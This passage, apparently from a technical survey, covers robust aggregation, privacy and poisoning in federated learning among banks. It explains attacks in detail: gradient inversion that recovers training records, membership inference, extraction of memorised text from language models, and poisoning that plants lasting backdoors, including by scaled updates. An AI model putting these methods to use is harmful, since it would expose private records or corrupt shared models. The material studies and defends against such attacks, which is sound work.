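2. Add up the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances to get the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score and discard the others.

With five banks and one attacker, each score is the sum of two squared distances. If the fifth bank sends 100, its score is about 19,600, while each update of 1.0 scores 0.01, so one of those is selected. The score must leave out the larger distances, because otherwise two attackers could cooperate. One would send an enormous update that moves the centre of all the updates far away, and the other would send that centre, which would then have the lowest score.

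| Rule | Fifth bank sends 100 | Fifth bank sends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Mean with values bounded at 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average of the four honest values is 1.0, so the last three rules do well here. They do worse with more attackers. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though most participants are honest. Krum's proof requires $n$ to be at least $2f+3$, so five banks can tolerate one attacker and seven can tolerate two.

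Krum's proof also requires the true gradient to be long compared with the scatter of the honest updates around it. For five banks, one of them an attacker, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires it to be more than 4.2 times as long as the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient. Gradients shrink as a model approaches its best parameters, so the guarantee tends to lapse late in training. *Fall of Empires* describes an attack for such conditions, in which the attackers all send the same small update pointing the wrong way. Because these updates are close to one another and not far from the honest ones, Krum may select one of them.

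Krum also wastes data by discarding every update but one. Many engineers prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. MultiKrum had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule by the largest possible squared distance between its result and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. No rule can get this ratio below $f/(n-2f)$, which is one third for one attacker among five banks and 2 for two attackers. For one attacker among five, their formulas put the ratio between 1 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum when it averages four updates. MultiKrum has the better guarantee because its upper bound is lower, but the ranges overlap, so it is not yet known which rule has the better worst case.

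The number of parameters also matters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares rules under the mild assumption that honest gradients have limited scatter in every direction. The worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean exceeds the best achievable error by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and is about 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. Small deviations in each parameter can add up to a large one overall.

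Under stronger assumptions the outlook is much better. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, considered $n$ participants with $s$ records each, of whom a share $\alpha$ are attackers. For loss functions with a single, well-defined minimum, no method can achieve an error below the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}},$$

and the trimmed mean achieves it. The second term is the ordinary sampling error that remains even if everyone is honest. For five banks with 200,000 payments each, one of them dishonest, the first term is 0.00045 and the second 0.001, leaving aside constants and logarithms. One bad bank in five would then add less than half of the error that was there anyway. This result assumes, however, that every record at every bank comes from the same distribution.

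### When honest participants disagree

Krum's proof also assumes that honest updates differ only by chance. Real banks have different customers and attract different criminals, and in the five-bank simulation no bank's training data contained all four kinds of fraud. Suppose four banks send 1.0 for some parameter and the fifth, the only one that has seen a new type of fraud, honestly sends 5.0. The mean is 1.8, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 1.0. All three rules discard the information that the other banks joined to get. The coordinator can't avoid this by examining the updates more closely, because an attacker could have sent the same 5.0.

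Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much such differences cost. They describe the disagreement among honest participants with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. If $g_i$ is the gradient on participant $i$'s data and $\bar g$ is the average over the honest participants, then

$$\text{average of } \|g_i - \bar g\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\|\bar g\|^2.$$

$G$ covers the disagreement that remains even where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient. Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a useful result unless

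$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The attackers must be fewer than half of the participants when $B$ is zero, fewer than a third when $B$ is 1, and fewer than a fifth when $B^2$ is 3. In the last case, one dishonest bank among five is too many.

Below that threshold some error still remains, of at least

$$\frac{G^2 f}{8\mu\,(n-2f-B^2 f)},$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. For one attacker among five, this lower bound triples as $B^2$ rises from 0 to 2. Collecting more payments at each bank would not remove it, because the banks' customers would still differ. The proof resembles that of Kearns and Li. The server receives the same messages in two scenarios in which different participants are honest, and no single model is good in both.

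These are worst-case results, and a real group of banks may do better. But the guarantees against a dishonest member are weakest when the banks' data differ most, which is also when the banks have the most to learn from one another.

One solution is to give the coordinator some trustworthy data of its own. FLTrust, one of the rules that Kasyap and colleagues implement, computes a reference update on a small clean dataset. It weights each participant's update by the cosine of its angle to the reference, or by zero if the angle is 90 degrees or more. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, instead turn each update towards such a reference and rescale it. They prove that training still converges when participants' data differ, under a looser limit on the share of attackers than usual. With either method, if the clean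 dataset contains no examples of the new fraud, the fifth bank's honest update may again look wrong. Someone also has to check the dataset, and every participant has to trust that person.

### Voting among separately trained models

The results so far concern average error or the distance between updates, but a fraud team may care more about a guarantee for one particular decision. Levine and Feizi (2020) provide one in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They use a hash function to assign each training record to one of $k$ groups, train a separate model on each group and take a vote among the models' predictions. The assignment depends only on the record, so adding or deleting a record changes one group and therefore at most one vote.

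Suppose 99 models vote on a payment, and 62 call it fraudulent while 37 call it legitimate. Twelve poisoned records can change at most 12 votes, so fraud would still win 50 to 49, but a thirteenth could reverse the result. In general, the result stays the same if the number of added or deleted records is no more than half the margin, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. This holds for any attack and any input, including inputs that contain a trigger. It requires training to be fully repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random numbers in advance.

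The certificate counts additions and deletions. Changing an existing record counts as one of each, because the old version leaves its group and the new version may land in another, so the vote of 62 to 37 is safe against only six altered records. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant of the method lets every model see all the unlabelled data while a changed label still affects only one group. The certificate covers only whether poisoning could have changed the answer, not whether the answer was correct.

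The guarantee is impractical for large attacks. Tolerating 250 poisoned records requires a margin of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models. If one bank divided its 200,000 payments among that many models, each would have fewer than 400 payments to learn from, including about two frauds. The guarantee also depends on how difficult the task is. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could certify the answer against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of everyday objects.

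Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that no defence can do much better. If the best learner needs $c$ clean examples to get a certain input right, they propose, then a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate only on the order of $N/c$ poisoned ones. With a million payments, a pattern that takes 1,000 examples to learn could survive about 1,000 poisoned records, but one that takes 50,000 could survive only about 20. Beyond that point, even a random sample just large enough to learn from would usually contain some poison. Wang and colleagues proved the rule for several simplified problems, but not in general. If it is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to use models that learn from fewer examples. They doubled the number of poisoned records that the defence was certified to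 tolerate on CIFAR-10, and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, by training on additional altered copies of the images, without losing accuracy. The conjecture also implies that rare frauds are the easiest to hide by poisoning, since a learner has to go through many payments before it has seen enough of them.

Partitioning by record does not stop a dishonest bank, because its 200,000 records would be spread across all the groups. The five banks could instead each train one model and let the five models vote. A dishonest bank would then control only one vote and could not overturn a 4 to 1 result. But each model would be trained only on its own bank's frauds, and the banks chose joint training to avoid that limitation.

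### How privacy noise helps and hurts

Differential privacy limits each record's influence on a trained model, which restricts what an attacker can achieve by poisoning the data as well as what a spy can learn from the model. With $\delta = 0$, applying the definition $k$ times shows that adding or removing $k$ records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose a model trained with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would, without poisoning, have a 1% chance of approving a certain fraudulent payment. Ten poisoned records can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With 50 records the factor is 148, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no protection. Privacy noise therefore defends against a handful of false records, provided that an honest trainer adds it.

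If people don't trust the organisation that collects the data, they can add the noise themselves before sending anything, which is called local differential privacy. Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation*, mention that Google, Apple and Microsoft have all used it. In its simplest form, randomised response, each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability $p = e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ and gives the opposite answer otherwise. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $p$ is about 0.62, and a person whose true answer is no still says yes with probability $q = 0.38$. The collector can't trust any single answer, but can estimate the number of people whose true answer is yes:

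$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{number of yes answers} - nq}{p-q}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who answered. Dividing by $p-q$, which is only 0.245, corrects for the noise but also magnifies the effect of every lie. An attacker who skips the randomisation and answers yes adds $(1-q)/(p-q)$, or about 2.5 people, to the estimate. Suppose a bank asks 1,000 customers whether they have been victims of a certain fraud, and 100 of them have. If everyone follows the rules, the estimate is about 100. If 50 fake customers join and all say yes, it rises to about 227.

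Stronger privacy makes this worse. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a false yes counts as 10.5 people. Nobody can identify the liars from their individual answers, because the method makes every answer deniable. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) analyses this attack, in which corrupted users always report the same value, and proves that the resulting limits on accuracy apply to every protocol in which users add their own noise. Attackers can also target rankings, for instance to push one item just past another. Zhan and colleagues found that recent defences against inflated counts performed poorly against such attacks. They also mention a design in which users give cryptographic proofs about their reports. These proofs can stop a user from skipping the randomisation, but not from lying about the true answer, which counts as one person on average.

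### Checking updates without seeing them

Martínez-Luaña and colleagues point out that robust aggregation usually assumes access to raw or lightly processed updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. If the five banks in the worked example had used secure aggregation, the coordinator would have received only the total, 104. It could have guessed that something was wrong, but not which bank was responsible, and it could not have computed a median. If the fifth bank had sent 2, the total would have been 6, which would have looked normal.

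Zero-knowledge proofs ease this conflict. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A bank first publishes a commitment to its update, which hides the contents and prevents the bank from changing them later. To prove that a hidden whole number lies between 0 and 63, the bank can commit to its six binary digits separately and prove that each is 0 or 1. It then shows that the digits, weighted by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, add up to the committed number. The checker can verify this sum without seeing the digits, because suitable commitments can be added without revealing their contents. A similar proof about the sum of the squared entries limits the length of a whole update. The bank must also prove that the committed update is the one it submits to secure aggregation, since otherwise it could prove the limit for one update and send another.

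The RoFL system adds proofs of this kind to secure aggregation, so the coordinator can enforce a norm bound on updates it never sees. EIFFeL and ACORN are related designs. Kasyap and colleagues classify RoFL and EIFFeL as secure against dishonest participants but not against a dishonest server. They also object that such systems usually support only simple rules like norm bounding.

Their own system, PRoVeFL, has servers compare updates scaled by a secret number. It does not rely on zero-knowledge proofs of bounds and can run Krum, the trimmed mean and other rules. Participants publish commitments to their updates, which the servers use to check one another's arithmetic, and an honest server that finds a mistake withholds its part of the decryption key. However, a dishonest bank and a server that cooperates with it could work out the secret number. If the bank knows that it sent 1.0 and the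 server sees 7.3, the number is 7.3, and they can use it to unscale everyone else's values. Kasyap and colleagues therefore add a random amount to each result, too small to change the order. Some secrecy is still lost because Krum compares distances, and even scaled distances show which banks' updates are similar.

Even with a proof that no update exceeds 2, the fifth bank in the worked example can move the average anywhere between 0.4 and 1.2 and push in the same direction every round. Yin and colleagues warn that false messages of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage. A fixed limit also becomes looser during training, as honest updates shrink. Once the four honest banks are sending about 0.1 each, a fifth bank that sends −2 makes the average −0.32 and reverses the direction of training. Some systems base the limit on the previous round's shared update, but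 Kasyap and colleagues object that it may not match the updates participants are sending now.

The attacker may not need to forge an update. If an insider relabels some frauds and then runs the agreed training program correctly, the resulting update may have a normal length. Proving that every training step was run correctly would not expose the false labels, because they were in the data before training began.

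## Experiments on what shared updates and models reveal

A bank that sends a model update instead of its records still sends numbers computed from those records. Researchers measure how much these numbers reveal by computing an update from known data and testing how much of that data an attack can recover.

Most of these attacks are forms of gradient inversion, in which an observer searches for data that would have produced the update it saw. The observer has the model, so it can work out the gradient that any invented record would cause. If $g$ is the observed gradient, it looks for

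$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; d\big(\nabla F(w; x),\, g\big),$$

where $x$ is the invented record and $d$ measures the difference between two gradients. It starts with random numbers and keeps adjusting them to make the difference smaller. This is much like training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the data change.

### Reading a record off a single layer

With some models the observer can skip the search. A neuron in the first layer of a simple network multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds a constant $b$, called the bias, to get $z$. It outputs $z$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let $c$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z$. For a single record that activates the neuron, the chain rule gives

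$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = c\,x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial b} = c.$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x_i$ exactly, and the observer doesn't need to know $c$. For example, if a payment of €240 is made at 3 a.m. from an account that is 2 days old, and $c = 0.5$, the weight gradients are 120, 1.5 and 1, and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by 0.5 gives back 240, 3 and 2.

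Training normally averages the gradients of several records, called a batch. Suppose a second payment, of €40 at 3 p.m. from an account 900 days old, activates the same neuron with $c = 0.3$. The division now gives €165 at half past seven from an account 339 days old, which matches neither payment.

A record that leaves a neuron at zero has no effect on that neuron's gradients, so some neurons' gradients may come from only one record in the batch. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) first recovered these records, then calculated their contributions to the update and subtracted them. This left other neurons' gradients with the contribution of a single record, so they could repeat the process. To tell real records from mixtures, they checked whether each candidate would have produced the bias gradients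 they observed.

The table shows the share of records recovered from photographs and from smartphone motion data, which, like payment data, comes as rows of numbers.

| Records in the batch | 64 | 128 | 256 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, coordinator only observes | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% | 11.9% |
| Motion data, coordinator only observes | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Motion data, coordinator alters the model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

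In the last row, the coordinator changes the biases before sending out the model, so that each neuron responds to a planned number of records. It needs a sample of similar data to do this well, and with one it recovered every record in batches of up to 512.

These results come from a small network with random starting weights and a single training step, a setup that is easier to attack than most real training. But the attack finds unusual records first, because they activate neurons that few other records do. This is worrying for fraud detection because, if payments behave the same way, the most unusual ones, which include many frauds, would leak most easily.

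### Attacks on image models

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced gradient inversion in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). Their attack recovered up to eight pictures at a time, at up to 64 × 64 pixels. A year later, in *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients instead of their lengths and favoured smooth pictures over noisy ones. They reconstructed single photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, and a few recognisable pictures from a batch of 100 small ones.

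Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested whether such searches work on the image models that people now use. They made the attack easier by using one photograph per update and assuming the attacker already knew its label. Of five modern classifiers, the attack recovered a partial picture only from Swin-T, and adding a second photograph to the batch reduced that to noise. It recovered nothing recognisable from three object detectors under normal training settings. In ResNet-18, an older network, the attack's success depended on a small design choice, whether a normalisation step came before or after the layer it served.

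Most of the team works at a federated-learning company. They tested only one target image per setting and excluded attackers who have a generative model trained on similar images. They warn that their conclusions do not cover the small networks common in medical imaging, which resemble the networks they attacked successfully.

Attackers can reconstruct images more accurately when they have extra information. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) examined image models adapted with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. Its attack also uses gradients that carry information about where each patch of the picture belongs. Adding these gradients to an older attack that uses a generative image model raised the similarity between reconstructions and originals from 0.13 to 0.63 for batches of four, on a scale where 1 means identical. The improvement was smaller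 for batches of 16 and 32.

The high recovery rates for photographs in the table are consistent with the findings of Valadi and colleagues. The division trick needs a first layer in which every neuron receives the whole input. Models that process tables of payments often have such a layer, but modern image models seldom do.

### Attacks on text and language-model fine-tuning

Text is harder for an attacker to search for than pictures, because there is usually no word halfway between two others. But in some language models, such as the word-counting model that McMahan and colleagues described, the non-zero entries of an update reveal which tokens the training text contained, so the attacker only has to work out their order.

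*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) uses a different leak. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the gradients of certain layers are mixtures of these lists. Mixing the lists of a few tokens can produce only a small part of all possible lists, just as two arrows in a room define a single flat plane. The attack looks for tokens whose lists lie in that part. On Gemma-3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, it recovered about 99% of the tokens in batches of one to four passages, and 92% in batches of eight. Each passage was only 16 tokens long. The method stops working when the batch contains about as many tokens as there are numbers in each list, usually a few thousand.

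A participant can attack the others without the coordinator's help. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) compared two successive versions of the shared model to get the average update, then subtracted the attacker's own contribution. They listed the tokens in the remainder, assembled candidate sentences, checked each against the update, and subtracted the confirmed sentences before trying again.

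In one test, four participants contributed 128 short pieces of film reviews. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of them exactly, and further passes brought the total to 100, with no false recoveries. With 512 even shorter pieces, the attack recovered 41 to 43%. It recovered all 32 emails in another set when they were cut to 48 tokens or fewer, but at 96 tokens a third of the sentences it reported were wrong. Recovery fell towards zero as the amount of text grew further. The full attack works only on models with a particular internal layout.

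Many organisations would fine-tune a language model with LoRA, which shares far fewer numbers. LoRA trains two thin tables, $A$ and $B$, and adds their product to a large table of weights $W$ instead of changing $W$ directly. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin tables have a width, or rank, of 4, the update contains 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The smaller update leaks less about the training text, but some of the text can still be recovered. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered four tokens from each layer of the language model BERT at rank 4. It recovered more at higher ranks, but recovery was worse for longer texts. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) also reports recovering text from LoRA updates.

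### How far batch size, secure aggregation and noise help

Secure aggregation makes records harder to recover in the same way as a larger batch. If every bank takes one training step from the same starting point, the sum the coordinator sees is the gradient of all their records together. Suppose five banks use 64 records each. If the figures for motion data carried over, an observing coordinator could read all 64 records from a single bank's update, but only about 8 or 9% of the 320 records behind the sum, and it would not know which bank each came from. If the coordinator is one of the banks, it could subtract its own update and recover about 11% of the remaining 256.

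This is a large reduction, but the attack still exposes about 30 records in one step. Shrikanth and colleagues did not run a secure aggregation protocol, but their attack uses only the combined update, which such a protocol would still reveal.

A coordinator that breaks the rules can get around secure aggregation. The altered model in the table exposed all the records in batches larger than 320, so combining five banks' updates would not have hidden them. The coordinator could also send four banks a model whose neurons never respond to anything, so that their updates contribute almost nothing and the sum is essentially the fifth bank's update. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese described this kind of attack in 2022. The banks can detect it by comparing hashes of the models they received, but this does not reveal an altered model that the coordinator sends to all of them.

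If adding random noise to the updates defeats an attack, that may only show that the attack is fragile. In experiments by Shrikanth and colleagues, every level of noise they tried reduced the number of sentences recovered exactly from 100 to zero, whereas clipping the updates without adding noise made no difference. Kalikman and colleagues found that the least noise they tried reduced an older attack's recovery from 94% of tokens to zero, but their own attack still recovered 97% of a single passage. With a hundred times as much noise, their attack recovered 71% of a single passage and 19% of a batch of eight.

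In a separate test, the model's accuracy hardly fell until the noise was another ten times stronger, so operators could have added more noise than was used against the attack. The noise level alone does not determine $\varepsilon$, which also depends on the clipping limit and the number of training steps. Organisations that want protection against future attacks need the full accounting of differential privacy, not just enough noise to defeat the latest attack.

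### What finished models reveal

Attackers can target a finished model without seeing any updates. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that even the model's ordinary users can be attackers.

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained only on records of fraud victims, finding that a person's record was included reveals that they were a victim. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. Stronger versions train many comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles.

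In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack could identify the texts used to train language models with up to a billion parameters. They drew members and non-members from the same collection of web text, so that the attack couldn't score well just by recognising that the non-members were newer. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack ranked the training text higher less than 70% of the time in realistic settings, compared with 50% for guessing.

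An average like this can hide a serious leak, because the harm depends on the false-positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack labels as members. A bank might have 100,000 customers, 1,000 of them in the training data.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members it flags | 50% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.01% |
| Members flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Non-members flagged | 4,950 | about 10 |
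| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 83% |

If members and non-members count equally, attack A is right 72.5% of the time and attack B 52.5%, barely better than chance. But B is far more dangerous to the people it flags, because someone could act on its answers.

The definition of differential privacy implies that, with $\delta = 0$, the share of members an attack flags is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, no attack can identify more than 0.03% of members if $\varepsilon = 1$, or 1.5% if $\varepsilon = 5$. Attack B's success rate would be possible only if $\varepsilon$ were above 6.2.

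Training-data extraction goes further and gets the model to reproduce the data. Wang and Luan describe how an attacker can combine the two attacks by generating many outputs and using membership inference to pick out the memorised ones. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, checked their outputs against a known original so that they could not mistake plausible invented text for memorised text. They got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce about 77% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, without having to bypass its safeguards.

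A famous novel is an extreme case, because training data collected from the web probably contain many copies and quotations of it. A customer record that appears only once should be much harder to extract. Organisations can lower the risk by removing duplicates before training, which matters most for text such as standard letters and repeated case notes.

### Which assumptions hold under contract

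Some conditions that look artificial in a laboratory are normal when a few organisations train together. Every participant has the full model. The coordinator is often a leading member, as Kuo and colleagues found in their interviews, so it has the similar data that a tampering coordinator needs. Few other updates are available to hide each member's. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi mention attacks that recover whole batches by altering the model over several rounds. They rule these out for phones because a phone may take part only once, but members such as banks return in every round for the whole project.

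The assumption about small batches is much less realistic. A bank that processes 200,000 payments before it sends an update is far outside the range of these experiments. This protects the bank only while those settings stay in place, and the coordinator often proposes them. Each bank's own software should therefore block any update computed from too few records. Random starting weights are also realistic only at the beginning of training, so the first rounds need the most care.

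A contract is more likely to deter a coordinator from tampering with models than from analysing updates for private information. Banks can keep a copy of every model they receive, and an altered one may later serve as evidence. A coordinator that only analyses updates leaves no such trace, because it was supposed to receive them and it works on its own computers. Secure aggregation and noise are most useful against this second kind of attack.

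Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The data protection authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, though not easily, and the project was not extended. Evidence that modern image models resist gradient inversion would not have addressed that concern, because the hospitals' model used tabular data. The motion-data experiment is a closer match, and its outcome depended mainly on how many records were used to compute each update.

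## Experiments on poisoning jointly trained models

Experiments measure the damage that particular attacks do to particular models, whereas theorems on robust aggregation put an upper bound on the damage the worst possible attacker could do. The measured damage ranges from almost nothing to total failure, mainly because researchers disagree about how many participants an attacker could control.

### Four ways to poison a shared model

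In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels on a participant's records without changing the training software. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found that a participant's update becomes larger and more harmful as the participant trains on more flipped records. Raj and colleagues describe a refinement that swaps the labels of classes whose examples look alike.

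Bagdasaryan and others showed in 2020 that an attacker who edits the update directly can replace the whole model. Suppose a shared parameter is 2.0, and the attacker has trained a backdoored model in which it is 3.0. Averaging over five equal banks will divide the attacker's change of 1.0 by five, so the attacker multiplies it by five and sends an update of 5.0. Honest updates are small late in training. If the other four banks send 0.02 each, the average update is 1.016 and the shared parameter becomes 3.016, very close to the attacker's target of 3.0. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, this method planted backdoors with a success rate above 90% in a model that predicts the next word of a text. The method is weak against norm bounding, which would shrink its large update.

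"A Little Is Enough" (Baruch and others, 2019) describes an attack that avoids large updates. Suppose 10 of 50 participants are attackers and the coordinator takes the median. The attackers need a majority of 26 values to move the median to their own value, so 16 honest values must lie further out than theirs. If honest values follow a bell curve, about 16 of the 40 lie more than a quarter of a standard deviation above the average, so the attackers can shift the median by about that much. The shift doesn't look unusual in any one parameter, but the attackers shift every parameter in every round. The method can fail when there are few participants. For one attacker among five banks, the formula in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *SoK*, a review and benchmark of such attacks, gives a shift of zero, and for two attackers it gives 0.43 standard deviations.

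A backdoor may fade after the attacker leaves, because honest participants keep changing the parameters that contain it. Neurotoxin, a later attack, makes backdoors last longer by storing them in parameters that honest participants hardly change. This is possible because honest updates mostly change a small number of parameters. This matters to the banks because expelling an attacker would not necessarily remove the backdoor.

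Most newer attacks combine or refine these ideas. In one, each attacker plants a different piece of the trigger. Another uses rare but natural inputs as the trigger, so nobody has to add an artificial mark. In a fraud model, the trigger could be a type of payment that the other banks almost never see.

### Rare attackers among many phones

Most earlier experiments on lowering a model's overall accuracy gave the attacker control of 20 to 50% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, considered this unrealistic. Google uses federated learning for its phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so an attacker controlling a quarter of the participants would need 250 million phones. To send false updates, the attacker would have to break into each phone's software. Buying phones for this purpose would cost about $25 each.

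They estimated that a realistic attacker could control at most 0.01% of participants if it manipulates updates, and 0.1% if it only corrupts data, which does not require breaking into the phone's software. For the keyboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones, and controlling them would cost $2.5 million.

They then simulated training with these shares. FEMNIST, a collection of 671,585 handwritten characters, supplied data for 34,000 participants, of whom the coordinator picked 50 in each of 500 rounds. For the other two tests, they divided the CIFAR-10 images among 1,000 participants and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000, and the coordinator picked 25 per round. All the attacks were untargeted, meaning they were designed to lower accuracy in general. The table shows the accuracy that plain averaging reached.

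| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% poison the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures are less exact than they look. Elsewhere in the same paper, accuracy on FEMNIST starts at 82.3% and falls by about 5 points under data poisoning and only 2 under model poisoning, which reverses the ranking of the two attacks. It is also unclear how the team simulated 0.01% of 1,000 or 5,000 participants, since that is less than one participant.

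With norm bounding, the trimmed mean or MultiKrum, the attacks reduced accuracy by no more than about one percentage point at these shares. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of participants manipulating updates, accuracy did not fall with the trimmed mean or MultiKrum, and fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding. Shejwalkar and colleagues favour norm bounding because it takes little more computation than averaging, while MultiKrum compares every pair of updates. Some robust rules also reduce accuracy. With no attacker, Krum reached only 46.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for averaging.

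They also recommend limiting how much data each participant may contribute. In their strongest data-poisoning tests, an attacker trained on 20,000 or 50,000 false records, while an honest participant had a few dozen records of its own. When they capped the attacker at 100 times the average amount, data poisoning had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even with plain averaging.

### Why plain averaging survived

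Shejwalkar and colleagues present their experiments as refuting the belief that a single attacker can stop averaging from working. Their results are compatible with the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues that no weighted average withstands even one Byzantine participant, because the theorem concerns rounds in which an attacker takes part, and the experiments had hardly any such rounds.

When the coordinator picks 50 participants at random and 0.01% of all participants are attackers, the chance that a round includes an attacker is about 0.5%, or two or three rounds in 500. Averaging did fail in those rounds, and Shejwalkar and colleagues report that a single selected model poisoner prevents any further learning. But they scored each run by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that learned well for 300 rounds and then collapsed would still score well.

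This way of scoring is reasonable if the operator notices the collapse and restores a saved copy. It is misleading for a service that trains continuously, because the attacker will eventually be picked again. Random selection does not protect the five banks, because every bank takes part in every round. In a 20-round run like the one in their simulation, a dishonest bank would have 20 opportunities to attack.

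### From phones to organisations

Shejwalkar and colleagues also examined cross-silo training and concluded that data poisoning has no effect there, even with plain averaging. They simulated organisations that collect data from many users, some of whom supply false records. Poisoning failed whether these users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations, because honest data far outweighed theirs. This is reassuring where fraudsters try to mislead a shared model through the payments they make.

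They did not test what happens if an organisation manipulates its updates. They argued instead that this is unlikely, because an outsider would have to break into a professionally maintained system and remain there during training, and a member that cheated would risk a lawsuit or prosecution. Contracts and good maintenance probably make such attacks rare, but they do much less to stop a dishonest employee or a thief with stolen credentials.

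The argument also concerns only how likely an attack is, not how much damage it would do. One compromised bank in five is 20% of the participants, 2,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for model poisoning on phones. Even in their example of concentrated data poisoning, all the false records went to one organisation out of 50, or 2%. The difference seems to matter, because in their own tests on phones, label flipping became effective against norm bounding once attackers made up about 10% of participants.

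Shejwalkar and colleagues also left out backdoors. They chose untargeted attacks partly because a loss of a few points of accuracy can go unnoticed when nobody knows how accurate the model should have been. That is plausible for the banks too, because even a weakened shared model could be far better than the ones they trained alone. But a criminal gains much more from a fraud model that approves particular payments than from one that is slightly worse for everyone. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although it hardly affects overall accuracy. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, treats backdoors in jointly trained credit and fraud models as a separate class of attack on financial AI.

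The finding that data poisoning fails in cross-silo training applies when a few dishonest customers try to make the model worse in general. It does not cover attacks through a compromised member or attacks that plant a backdoor.

### FLPoison: 15 attacks against 17 defences

Researchers usually test a new defence against a few attacks of their own choosing, which makes the results hard to compare. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a common test, FLPoison, and ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They trained models on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images, with two training methods and with data that were either similar or different across participants, giving 2,040 combinations. All participants took part in every round, as they would if a group of banks trained a model together.

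The table gives averages over the attacks, the training methods and both ways of dividing the data. FLTrust compares updates with one computed on a small clean dataset. FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens the long ones and adds noise.

| Rule | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under data poisoning, MNIST | Attack success rate under data poisoning, MNIST |
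|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 89.6% | 76.7% |
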